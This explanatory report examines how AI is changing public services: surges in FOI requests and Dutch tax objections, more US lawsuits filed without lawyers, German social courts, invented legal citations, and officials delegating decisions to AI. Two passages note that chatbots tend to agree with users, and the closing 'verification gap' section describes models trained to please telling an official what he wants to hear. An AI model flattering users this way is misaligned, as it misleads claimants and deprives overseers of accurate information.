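They argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. This argument is weaker than it appears because the mistakes need not be independent. Officials everywhere read the same news about AI, and a minister may find it easier to blame a new technology than to admit that an office has too few staff. The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026), an Australian opinion article, makes a similar accusation. But the method also misses cases. An official may recognise a long letter written by AI, but a short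 online form looks the same whether a person or AI filled it in.

The most convincing evidence is about what requests made with AI look like. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), guidance from the UK's information regulator, the ICO, reports that staff who handle requests find that these can be very long and repetitive. Staff can also struggle to work out what the person wants. The guidance warns that the requests may cite rulings that do not exist. The ICO is more cautious about whether AI has increased the number of requests, writing only that it "may explain" the rise that many public bodies saw in 2025.

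### Objections to Dutch property valuations

Schmitz and colleagues include objections to Dutch property valuations among the more severe cases in their dataset. Municipalities value about 9.5 million properties each year for tax. Many owners have objected through "no cure, no pay" firms, which charge nothing if the objection fails. The table uses figures for homes from *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026), a report by the Waarderingskamer, which supervises the valuations. The figures for other objections were calculated by subtraction, and the 2026 figures cover only the first part of the year.

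| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes under objection | 685,000 | 355,000 | 286,000 | 220,000 |
| Filed by no-cure-no-pay firms | 305,000 | 188,000 | 154,000 | 36,000 |
| Other objections | 380,000 | 167,000 | 132,000 | 184,000 |
| Average rise in home values | 17.0% | 2.8% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Objections upheld | 33.7% | 33.8% | 30.2% | not yet known |

Objections fell by about two-thirds while AI became far better at writing them. A reform had stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain kinds of request. The Waarderingskamer attributes most of the latest drop to reduced activity by these firms, which hardly advertised in early 2026. Municipalities paid €14.5 million in compensation for the cost of proceedings in 2025, down from €41 million in 2023.

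The supervisor never mentions AI as a cause of objections. The other objections rose by about 39 percent in 2026, and AI may have helped some owners write their own. But home values also rose almost twice as fast as the year before, and some owners who would have used a firm probably objected themselves. The Dutch case is therefore poor evidence that AI floods services, though it does give good evidence that a government can reduce a surge by changing what intermediaries earn from it.

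### Freedom of information in Australia

Australian federal agencies and ministers received 43,456 freedom-of-information requests in 2024–25, up 25 percent in a year, according to *Key issues*, a chapter of a parliamentary committee's report on a bill to change the law. The bill, which the government introduced in 2025, would have allowed application fees, banned anonymous requests and let agencies refuse any request likely to take more than 40 hours.

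The health minister, Mark Butler, defended the fee by claiming that anonymous requests were inundating the government and that AI or bots had produced many of them. But *No bots about it* (Johnson, 2025) reported that officials at a Senate hearing in October 2025 could not give a concrete example of a request from a bot. One official made the more modest claim that some people were using AI to write requests, and that these were often long and hard to understand.

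Surges can also have other causes. Requests to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, rose almost 24-fold in 2023–24. The regulator said many were part of a campaign to divert its staff from other work, and campaigners acknowledged this on social media.

The fee would have raised little money. The bill exempted people seeking their own personal information, who made 74 percent of all requests in 2024–25. If every other applicant had paid $50, the fee that critics and press reports expected, the government would have collected about $565,000 a year, not counting fees for reviews. Public servants spent more than a million hours on requests in 2023–24, so the fee could have cut costs only by discouraging people from making requests.

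Australia's lower house passed the *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* in November 2025, but the bill left the Senate's agenda on 5 March 2026 (Parliament of Australia, 2025). InDaily Queensland's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026) reported that the government had backed down after staunch opposition. In October 2026, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC, 2026) said its latest annual report showed growing demand from people using their privacy and information rights. Clancy Moore of Transparency International Australia welcomed the bill's defeat but told LSJ that delay and under-resourcing still plagued the system (*Government backs down on FOI law reforms*).

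### What governments can do

In 56 percent of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded explicitly to the surge. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added obstacles such as fees or limits in 14, and made only minor redesigns in 13.

| Response | Speed | Cost to the government | Who may lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees, limits on requests, in-person appointments | Fast, even during a surge | Low | Poorer people, people with weak digital skills, frequent users such as reporters |
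| Smaller payments or narrower eligibility | Slow, because it usually takes legislation | Saves money | People who depend on the benefit |
| Redesign, such as structured forms, digital identity and payment without an application | Often years | High at first, lower later | People without a digital identity, unless they have another route |
| AI in processing | Fast for single steps, slower for whole decisions because of legal limits | Moderate, with a risk of dependence on one supplier | People whose claims a system wrongly rejects |

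Under the filing rule, adding a $50 fee to the $5 cost of filing with AI raises the lowest chance of success that makes filing worthwhile from 1 percent to 11 percent, which removes most of the weak claims. But the fee also raises the cost of filing without AI from $80 to $130, leaving people who do not use AI worse off than if nobody had ever had it.

Charging $50 only to people whose claims fail would deter almost the same claims as charging everyone $50, those with less than a 10 percent chance of success. But someone with a 90 percent chance would pay $5 on average instead of $50. This works only if officials usually decide correctly, and people who can't afford to lose $50 may still not apply.

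For freedom of information requests, the rule leaves out most of the benefit. A document that a reporter obtains and publishes is a public good, but the reporter pays the whole fee. At $50 a request, a small outlet that makes 100 requests a year would pay $5,000. The Australian Lawyers Alliance told the committee that this fee would hinder small media outlets and private citizens, while hostile foreign governments and big businesses would pay it easily.

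Fees and limits on the number of requests also do little to reduce the length of each request, which is a serious weakness because requests became more complex in nine out of ten of the cases. Structured forms address the problem more directly because they can restrict how much a person submits. Digital identity lets an office cap the number of requests per person and fill in information it already holds, which reduces work for both the office and the person. More than 100 jurisdictions already have digital identity systems, although their quality varies greatly.

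Extra capacity can greatly reduce delays when an office is working near its limit. If the office with 990 arrivals a week raises its capacity from 1,000 to 1,100, the average delay falls to one-eleventh of what it was. AI might provide that extra 10 percent even if it only sorts incoming cases. Waarderingskamer's *AI handreiking voor de WOZ-uitvoering* (2026), a guide for Dutch valuation offices, suggests using AI to categorise objections but requires a human check.

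Schmitz and colleagues conclude that surges in applications and complaints do not pose a severe operational risk to governments. The strain so far is moderate, and governments have contained earlier surges by making it harder to file. The researchers worry more that these obstacles will limit people's access to services. Redesigning a service takes years, so a government that waits until a surge arrives will have little choice but to add obstacles. The researchers recommend that governments find out now which services are most exposed, connect those services to digital identity, and check which responses would be legal.

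They did not measure whether the responses in their dataset succeeded, so their confidence that obstacles will work rests on precedent. They cite the return of Australia's information fees as apparently effective, but those fees never took effect. The worry about access is better supported, since fees and appointments often most deter the people who already found it hardest to apply.

### People who were entitled all along

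*When AI floods government services* (2026), an article from the Dutch research institute TNO, describes the same surge as both better access and greater pressure. How good or bad a surge is depends largely on who the additional applicants are. If most have valid claims, then before the surge people were going without what they were legally entitled to.

Earlier technologies that made public services easier to access also led people to use them more. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study in Boston, where an app for requesting city services led to a 33 percent increase in reports, and research finding that online voter registration consistently raises enrolment. These studies support the idea that effort keeps people away, but they do not show whether AI brings in people who are entitled to a benefit. The dataset of 84 cases does not record how many of the extra claims succeeded. People now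 contest refusals more often in German social courts, but Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants' chances of winning had improved.

The Dutch restrictions may have discouraged good objections as well as bad ones. The number of successful objections fell from about 231,000 in 2023 to 86,000 in 2025, and the share that succeeded fell from 33.7 percent to 30.2 percent. If the surge had consisted mainly of weak objections, that share should have risen once the surge ended. But there may also have been fewer mistakes to correct, because home values rose much faster in 2023 and municipalities may have become more accurate since then.

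Higher take-up costs money even if an office handles every claim on time. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, and some governments knowingly tolerate burdens that keep people from claiming. Suppose 80 of every 100 entitled people claim a benefit and the budget assumes this will continue. If AI helps the other 20 to claim, the government has to spend 25 percent more or cut each payment by a fifth. If it cuts payments, the new claimants' money comes from people who were already claiming and may be just as poor.

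## How AI changes access to courts and the work of judges

Courts help strangers cooperate by making promises enforceable. Suppose a job costs a builder $10,000 and earns him a $1,000 profit if the customer pays, but one customer in five never does. If he can't recover anything from that customer, he loses an average of $1,200 a job and will refuse to work for people he doesn't know. If a court recovers $8,000 for him each time, he gains an average of $400 a job. But if the case takes so long that the money is worth only $4,000 to him when it arrives, he loses an average of $400 a job and will again refuse to work for strangers.

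Courts also review what officials do. Judges usually give their reasons in public, which helps people in similar disputes predict how a court would rule and settle without suing. AI can affect these functions by changing who comes to court, what they file and how judges work.

### More people sue without a lawyer

A person who goes to court without a lawyer is called a self-represented litigant, or "pro se" in the US. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million civil cases from US federal courts between October 2007 and September 2025, excluding prisoner petitions. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33 percent of the cases before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 16.94 percent afterwards. In the last quarter of the data, they brought 22.3 percent.

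The share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release and by about 3 points a year afterwards, with no statistically significant jump at the release itself. The gradual increase fits people slowly hearing about a tool and learning to use it, whereas a change in court rules would more likely have caused a sudden jump.

Self-represented filings rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while filings by lawyers fell by only about 3 percent. This suggests that many of the new plaintiffs would otherwise not have sued. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) explains why with a model that adds the option of hiring a lawyer to the filing rule for applications and complaints.

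Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins half the time, while a person acting alone wins one time in ten and spends the equivalent of $1,000 on drafting. Acting alone is then the best choice for claims worth between $10,000 and $22,500. Smaller claims are not worth bringing, and larger ones justify a lawyer. If AI cuts the drafting cost to $200, the range widens to between $2,000 and $24,500. Of the added range, $8,000 covers claims that people would otherwise have given up on, and $2,000 covers claims for which they would have hired a lawyer.

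### Whether AI caused the rise

ChatGPT became available across the United States at the same time, so there is no district without it to serve as a comparison. Cohen-Sasson's figures therefore show an association, and something else that changed in the same years could have sent more people to court.

Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI writing in 12,842 complaints from civil rights cases and a mixed category called "other statutory". The measure combines three features of AI-written prose: sentences of similar length, words that language models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some people write this way without AI, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of complaints that met the measure's threshold before ChatGPT. The net increase was 13.9 percentage points for freely written complaints, 4.3 points for those on a court's standard form, and 9.8 points overall.

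The increase over the old quarterly average makes up about 35 percent of self-represented filings since ChatGPT's release. Even if every complaint with visible AI drafting would not otherwise have been filed, these complaints would account for less than a third of that increase. The comparison is rough, because the complaints come from only two categories of case and people can get advice from AI without copying its text, but it suggests that other causes could explain much of the increase.

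Zhang and colleagues compared the change in self-representation among non-prisoners with the change among prisoners in the same district, across 89 federal districts. A local change that affects both groups equally, such as a new way of recording cases, would not alter this comparison. Compared with fiscal year 2022, the gap between the groups had changed by 0.3 percentage points in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025. The 2025 figure was 5.7 after the researchers adjusted for an earlier trend.

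Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group. About nine in ten already represented themselves, so that share had little room to rise. It fell slightly, which accounts for part of the 6.6 points. The share among everyone else rose by 5.2 points. The comparison also can't rule out other causes that affected only people outside prison.

The results by type of suit are more informative. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff. Cohen-Sasson compared the whole period before ChatGPT with the whole period after it. Zhang and colleagues compared the average for fiscal years 2010 to 2022 with 2025 alone, so the sizes of the changes in the two columns are not directly comparable.

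| Type of suit | Cohen-Sasson | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | +7.4 | +12.4 |
| Other statutory | +8.3 | +10.3 |
| Real property | +7.2 | +4.5 |
| Torts (injuries and other wrongs) | +5.2 | +2.4 |
| Contract | +3.3 | +2.5 |
| Labour | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| Intellectual property | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Social security | −2.3 | −2.4 |
| Immigration | −3.7 | −2.8 |

The share rose most in suits where the plaintiff has to write an account of what happened. It barely moved in patent and copyright cases, which need specialist knowledge throughout, and it fell in social security cases, where representatives with capped fees handle most claims. Zhang and colleagues also found no rise in California's small claims courts, where the form is one page long and lawyers are not allowed to appear. This pattern fits the idea that AI makes drafting easier. The immigration figures are hard to interpret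 because petitions from detainees multiplied in 2025.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes other explanations for the rise in federal filings that Shah and Levy (2026) documented in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. It cites growing household debt and federal agencies pulling back from suing on people's behalf. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division had frozen new litigation.

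Debt is a weak explanation for the rise in self-representation in federal courts. People who can't pay their debts usually appear as defendants, and Shah and Levy found that the number of self-represented defendants fell. The number of cases with self-represented plaintiffs roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year in fiscal years 2015 to 2022 to 39,167 in 2025. In the districts that Zhang and colleagues studied, the self-represented share stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent from 2005 to 2022, including during the Great Recession.

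The political explanation is harder to dismiss because it fits the large rise in civil rights cases and the steep increase in 2025, and the comparison with prisoners can't rule it out. But the national share had already risen from 11.4 percent to 14.5 percent in fiscal year 2024, before the new administration took office.

Georgetown Law also criticises Shah and Levy's use of AI-detection software, which can mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text. Shah and Levy ran the software on 200 federal complaints from each year since 2019, including complaints by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, then 1 percent in 2023 and 18 percent in early 2026. Non-native speakers also filed complaints before 2023, yet the software raised almost no false alarms in those years, which answers much of this criticism. The software may still miss AI text that people have reworded.

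Two studies, one by Cohen-Sasson and one by Zhang and colleagues, together show that self-representation rose sharply after 2022, kept accelerating, and rose mainly in suits that require a lot of drafting. The studies used overlapping federal records, so the second does not independently confirm the first. AI probably contributed to the rise, but neither study shows how much of it would have happened anyway.

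The results also may not apply to state and local courts, which handle more than 90 percent of American civil litigation. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect there because the rules are simpler. But the flat figures from California's small claims courts suggest a smaller effect in the simplest cases, where drafting was never much of an obstacle.

### German social courts and British money claims

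German social courts hear disputes over benefits and social insurance. According to Schmitz and colleagues, some of these courts attributed a 55 percent rise in their cases in 2025 largely to AI. New cases rose much less across whole states: by 8.2 percent in Saxony (Sächsische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit, *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit*), about 9 percent in Brandenburg and 16 percent in Berlin (Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg, 2026), and almost 20 percent in Hesse (Hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit, 2026).

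The courts suspect AI use most strongly in urgent applications, which ask a judge for a provisional order before the main case ends. In Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the court's president wrote that much pointed to AI as the main reason for a sudden rise in such applications, especially in the second half of 2025. This is an informed judgement by someone who sees the files, not a count of AI-written applications.

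The Hessian courts also attributed the rise to a strained economy and a higher cost of living, which lead more people to claim benefits. The rise started from a low level. VdK (2026), a German welfare association, calculates that new social-court cases fell by 182,099 nationwide between 2010 and 2024. In North Rhine-Westphalia, Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) lists 66,308 new claims for 2025, 9.3 percent more than the year before but well below the 89,384 in 2018.

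Claimants have a reason to turn to AI because specialist lawyers are scarce. A Bundestag paper counts 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law. The paper also includes a question to the federal government about whether AI-written submissions were increasing in other branches of the courts. The government replied that it knew people used AI to write submissions but had no concrete findings on a current increase.

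The British evidence is thinner. Schmitz and colleagues include the UK's online services for money claims, such as unpaid debts, among their 84 cases, and classify the surge there as an increase in both volume and complexity. This is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that AI brought more people to court or that their claims had merit.

### Invented citations

AI systems sometimes cite court rulings that don't exist, or misrepresent ones that do. By April 2026, the German civil-liberties group Aktion Freiheit statt Angst had cited more than 1,300 court cases involving AI errors, and it believed there were many more (*Kennzeichnungspflicht für KI Dokumente*, 2026). Such a total doesn't show how often AI makes these mistakes, because nobody knows how many filings people have written with AI. The total can also grow because judges have learned to look for the mistakes.

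Invented rulings are especially damaging in countries such as the United States and Britain, where judges rely heavily on earlier decisions, but they create work for courts everywhere. NRV (2026), a German judges' association, notes that courts have to examine AI-written submissions carefully even when parts are irrelevant or false.

Extra citations add to that work. Cohen-Sasson found a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words in freely written complaints that the AI measure flagged, against 4.40 in the others. In a 5,000-word complaint, that is about 30 citations instead of 22. Assuming five minutes per citation for illustration, checking them would take two and a half hours instead of less than two. The other side's lawyer may have to do the same work and bill a client for it.

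Courts have punished some litigants for such errors. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, a 2026 paper on how to test AI for people without lawyers, cites a May 2026 employers' guide, which it lists as a round-up of recent sanctions against plaintiffs who used ChatGPT. The guide's title describes it as a "playbook" for attacking these plaintiffs' use of AI. A person with a good claim may therefore harm their case with one false citation that a lawyer would have caught.

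### How the cases end

More filings improve access to justice only if people get something from them. Among finished cases with freely written complaints filed since ChatGPT's release, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of those that Cohen-Sasson's measure flagged and 53.6 percent of the rest. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered the complaint (47.8 percent, compared with 39.0 percent of the rest).

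Few plaintiffs in either group won. Only 47 flagged cases and 333 unflagged ones ended in a clear judgment for one side. Plaintiffs won three of the flagged cases (6.4 percent) and 28 of the unflagged ones (8.4 percent), far too few to tell whether AI helps or hurts. Many recent cases are also still open, so all these figures overrepresent cases that ended quickly.

Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons why polished complaints might do worse, though the data can't distinguish between them. Federal judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible, and AI may supply citations more readily than a convincing account of what happened to the plaintiff. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weaker cases. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which could make a weak claim seem stronger to the person bringing it.

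Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes across all self-represented cases. Of those that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 percent before AI and 63 percent after it, and settlements rose from about 20 percent to 23 percent. This is compatible with Cohen-Sasson's result because flagged complaints are about a sixth of the finished cases in that comparison, so a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher for them would raise the overall rate by little more than one point.

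The best evidence that AI has widened access is the number of settlements. Self-represented parties used to settle about 390 cases a quarter within 180 days of filing, and by mid-2025 they were settling more than 900. If AI helped to bring those additional cases, it helped hundreds of people a quarter to reach a settlement. Nobody has measured what the settlements were worth, and some may have been small payments to end a case. Levy told MLex (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*) that wins by self-represented litigants were still "very, very, very rare" and that the gain in access was unclear.

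The new plaintiffs do not seem to be mainly habitual litigants. Of the flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4 percent came from people who had not appeared in it before, compared with 70.2 percent of other complaints. Poorer plaintiffs gained access too, though less than others did. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who obtained a fee waiver, which is for people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3 percent to 35.9 percent. But total filings grew so much that, if those rates apply to all the cases in the study, the number of people with fee waivers still rose by about 31 percent.

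German data on outcomes are hard to interpret. In Saxony, claimants won 21.22 percent of the claims that judges decided in 2025, down from 23.35 percent in 2024, according to Sächsische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit. But the rate had already fallen from 26.34 percent in 2022, and some of the 2025 decisions must concern claims from before the surge. The rate also leaves out 1,403 cases in which the authorities conceded and 5,643 in which claimants withdrew.

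### Delay and cost

Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases in American federal courts from fiscal years 2023 to 2025 were about as likely to end within 180 days as those from 2015 to 2019. This suggests that AI has not overwhelmed these courts, because cases should be taking longer if it had.

The work in each case has grown, though. Courts record every filing, order and hearing as a docket entry. By the second quarter of 2025, a self-represented case produced 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Because the number of cases also rose, total entries for an average court increased 158 percent. Cases with no self-represented party went from 18.2 entries to 22.5.

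Stable case durations are only partly reassuring. In the queue model for public offices, delays stay short while there is spare capacity, then lengthen quickly as it runs out. Judges and clerks may also be keeping up by spending less time on each case, which neither durations nor docket entries would show.

Similarly, the Duisburg court's pending cases grew by 4.4 percent in 2025, yet the average length of a case fell from 14.8 months to 13.65. The nearby Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen closed 11.6 percent more cases than the year before, and its urgent proceedings still took only about 0.8 months, according to its *Pressemappe 2026* (2026). But the average length can fall because a court closes many easy cases while difficult ones wait.

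Across North Rhine-Westphalia, the backlog of ordinary claims grew by 4.3 percent to 84,702. The state's courts closed about 3,300 fewer claims than in 2024. If they had closed as many as before, the backlog would have stayed almost level despite the additional claims. The figures don't show why the courts closed fewer claims. More demanding submissions could be the reason, but so could staff shortages.

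Self-represented plaintiffs account for only part of the extra work. In the 89 districts that Zhang and colleagues studied, their cases grew by about 19,000 between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, while cases in which everyone had a lawyer grew by about 36,000. This comparison depends on the base year, because even after that growth, cases with lawyers were 3 percent below their 2019 level. Georgetown Law adds that companies suing over debts can use AI to file in bulk, and objects to treating people without lawyers as the burden.

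Households as a whole show no sign yet of spending less on legal help. Zhang and colleagues found that real household spending on legal services was 12.1 percent above its 2010–2019 trend in 2025. It was already 8.9 percent above trend in 2022, so AI can't explain most of the difference. Individuals may still have saved a great deal by suing without a lawyer, since the $405 in federal filing fees is far less than most lawyers would charge for a lawsuit. Some of the cost has probably moved to opponents and courts, but no study has estimated how much.

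In November 2026, Germany's state justice ministers called for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a fee (taz, 2026). People who apply urgently for basic benefits are among those least able to pay a fee. The NRV instead suggests a simple online route into the social courts with help for claimants, modelled on pilot projects in the civil courts. Such a route could also make submissions shorter and more relevant.

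### Judges' own use of AI

Courts can't easily hire more judges when their work increases. In the United States, Congress sets the number of federal judges, which has grown only modestly for decades. Shah and Levy therefore suggest giving judges more help from AI, or sending simple cases to magistrate judges and lower courts. They also raise the possibility of a new lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly with AI.

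Germany is preparing its courts for wider use of AI. heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court* describes a joint federal and state strategy from summer 2025 that includes money for AI projects and training for court staff in the technical, legal and ethical issues. The presidents of the higher regional courts (Oberlandesgerichte) called their paper on the subject, *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026* (2026), a snapshot of a continuing process. The strategy and training do not show whether AI makes judgments faster or better.

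Tests of legal work give some idea of what a judge could safely hand over to AI. Zhang and colleagues, whose employer publishes its own legal benchmarks, collected results from several independent benchmarks. On LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, the best score rose from roughly 64 percent in early 2023 to 89 percent in October 2026. On a benchmark of longer tasks from the legal-AI company Harvey, the share of tasks that the best system completed without missing any requirement rose from about 7 percent in May 2026 to 25 percent in October.

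In a separate evaluation on Harvey's benchmark, the best model without special additions met about 83 percent of the individual requirements. If a ruling depended on ten points and a system had an 83 percent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it would get all ten right only about 16 percent of the time.

These tests measure lawyers' work rather than judging, and scores are rising quickly. For now, the results support using AI for jobs where a mistake is easy to spot, such as sorting new cases or checking whether a cited ruling exists. Using AI to draft a judgment is riskier, because the judge has to find the wrong point among nine correct ones, and the losing party is entitled to reasons that the judge has thought through.

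## What happens when officials delegate decisions to AI

Benefits offices, tax departments and licensing bodies decide far more cases than judges do, mostly in private and often within minutes. Courts review only a small share of these decisions. Governments have used computers for parts of this work for decades, but officials still did most of the reading and writing. Language models can now do both, so an official may sign a decision after doing very little of the work.

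### The steps of an administrative decision

AI can help at every step of handling a disability benefit claim. An official gathers the record, selects the facts that matter, drafts a decision, makes it, and explains it to the claimant. If the claimant objects, someone hears an appeal.

| Step | What AI can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gather the record | Find medical letters, earlier claims and payment data | The search misses a document and nobody notices |
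| Select | Rank and summarise the documents | The summary leaves out the one letter that supports the claim |
| Draft | Propose a decision with reasons | A fluent draft discourages the official from considering another answer |
| Decide | Recommend an outcome or, in simple cases, issue it | The official approves without checking |
| Explain | Write to the claimant in plain language | The letter gives plausible reasons that did not produce the result |
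| Hear an appeal | Summarise the objection and compare it with past cases | The reviewer relies on the same faulty summary as the first official |

Mistakes in gathering and selecting information are especially hard to correct. If an AI summary omits a hospital consultant's letter, the draft, the decision and the explanation can all agree with one another and still be wrong. An appeal helps only if the reviewer checks the original file.

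Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described an earlier stage of this change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). They focused on discretion, an official's freedom to choose among lawful outcomes. In a street-level bureaucracy, staff who meet the public hold much of it. In a screen-level bureaucracy, staff enter facts into software that guides them towards a result. In a system-level bureaucracy, software processes whole cases, and discretion passes to the people who turn the law into data fields and rules.

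A claimant might send a form four days late because she was in hospital. A caseworker could excuse her. If an automated system decides instead, its designer has already settled the outcome for everyone in her position by programming either a strict deadline or a five-day grace period. People in the same circumstances then get the same result, and a caseworker's mood or prejudice matters less. But the designer never meets the claimants, and a mistake in the rule affects every case it covers.

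Language models could restore some of the flexibility that fixed rules removed, because they can consider a letter explaining that someone missed a deadline while in hospital. They also make discretion harder to locate. A lawyer can read and challenge a programmed deadline, but with a language model, much of the discretion lies in the choice of model, the instructions it receives and the documents it can search. An update from the supplier could change the outcome of similar cases without any change in the law.

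### The case for delegation

In its September 2026 report *Leading in the Age of AI*, the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, argued for much wider use of AI. According to The National, the institute wants governments to use AI to identify threats and to simulate the likely effects of policies before adopting them. It also recommends secure data systems shared between departments and a lasting record of past decisions and their lessons. Blair wrote that AI could give developing countries access to scarce expertise and help richer ones improve services without ever-rising taxes.

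The institute would "automate intelligence to elevate judgment", leaving decisions and democratic responsibility with people. It argues that AI can set out the options, but politicians must choose which risks to accept. This division is hard to maintain because whoever prepares the options influences the choice, and a minister shown three simulated policies is unlikely to pick a fourth.

The institute also wants governments to build AI into the way they operate instead of adopting it through individual tools and small experiments. Small experiments are how a government finds out which tasks AI does well, though they can also become an excuse for never changing anything. The results so far vary a great deal between tasks.

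### Time saved and work done

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial in which 20,000 staff in 12 British public organisations had access to Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software, for three months in late 2024. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 days over a working year. The UK government's press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, presented the result alongside a drive to save £45 billion.

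The 26 minutes came from users' own estimates, with no comparison group. Each user chose a range, and the researchers averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. Of the 20,000 people, 7,115 answered the survey, and they seem to have been keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2 percent of respondents had not used it at all, while about 20 percent of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who didn't answer saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes.

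The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, studied the use of its own 1,000 licences more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Staff kept diaries of each task they used Copilot for, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The evaluators counted the time spent on a task as lost if the user discarded the output or did the task only because Copilot was available. This adjustment cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. Drafting documents still saved the most time, at 1.3 hours per task.

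The evaluators also watched six Copilot users and five non-users do set tasks, and scored the results for accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
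| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, differences in individual skill could explain the result in any row. But the slides illustrate why time alone is a poor measure, since Copilot users finished them almost eight minutes sooner but their work was far less accurate.

The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. It had collected little data, so productivity may have risen undetected. Some users spent the saved time on strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. Even when staff use the time well, faster drafting will not speed up a benefits decision that is waiting for a doctor's report.

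Self-reported time savings can be large in technical work too. Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* describes a trial in which government developers and engineers used AI coding assistants. The trial's report warned that respondents might have been too optimistic or counted the same minutes under more than one task.

Randomised trials that score the work avoid most of these problems. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a trial at the Central Bank of Ireland in which 143 staff, about 7 percent of the workforce, did a document comprehension task and a data analysis task. The researchers registered their plan in advance and concluded that AI can significantly improve performance and productivity, but that the effect depends on the task. The AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, has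 designed a randomised trial of general work activities that require no specialist knowledge. This makes the results relevant to many jobs, but less relevant to benefits decisions, which require knowledge of the law and the claimant. A trial of delegated decisions would have to count correct decisions, successful appeals and the weeks claimants wait.

Some agencies are cutting staff without waiting for such evidence. According to Savage Minds' critical commentary *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*, the US General Services Administration announced in April 2026 that it planned to automate 1 million work hours a year. The agency, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, had cut nearly 40 percent of its staff since October 2024.

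If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, a million hours is the work of about 560 people. If a hypothetical agency of 10,000 people lost 40 percent of its staff, or 4,000 people, automation on this scale would replace about a seventh of the lost labour. The remaining staff would have to work faster or do less, and checking is easy to cut back on. The million hours is also a target, which an agency could miss after the staff have gone.

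### The verification gap

The verification gap is the difference between what an official formally approves and what that official can check. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that AI widens this gap and so shifts power without changing anyone's legal authority. The official still signs, but the outcome increasingly depends on whoever controls which documents the system retrieves, how it ranks them and what it drafts.

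Niu bases the model on imperial China, where emperors had the final say but could not read every report from a vast territory. Tang emperors sent military communications through palace eunuchs because the civil service was too slow. The eunuchs began as messengers, then gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Under the Ming, secretaries drafted replies for the emperor to approve. Niu compares the eunuchs to the search and ranking systems that select documents for an official, and the secretaries to language models that write the first draft.

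A third comparison involves Zhao Gao, a Qin dynasty chancellor who presented a deer to the emperor, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer. Niu likens this to training that rewards a language model for answers people like, which can teach it to agree with a user who is wrong. The comparison is loose, because Zhao Gao was terrorising people who knew the truth, whereas an official misled by an agreeable system may not know that anything is wrong. But in both cases the person in charge stops receiving unwelcome information.

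Even well-meaning officials with hundreds of cases waiting will accept most AI drafts without checking them, especially if the last 50 were fine. Checking a draft means reopening the file and working through the evidence, whereas accepting it takes a click. Drafts still need checking when the system can search real documents. Niu cites a 2024 test in which leading legal research tools with this ability gave false or unsupported answers roughly 17 to 33 percent of the time, though newer tools may do better.

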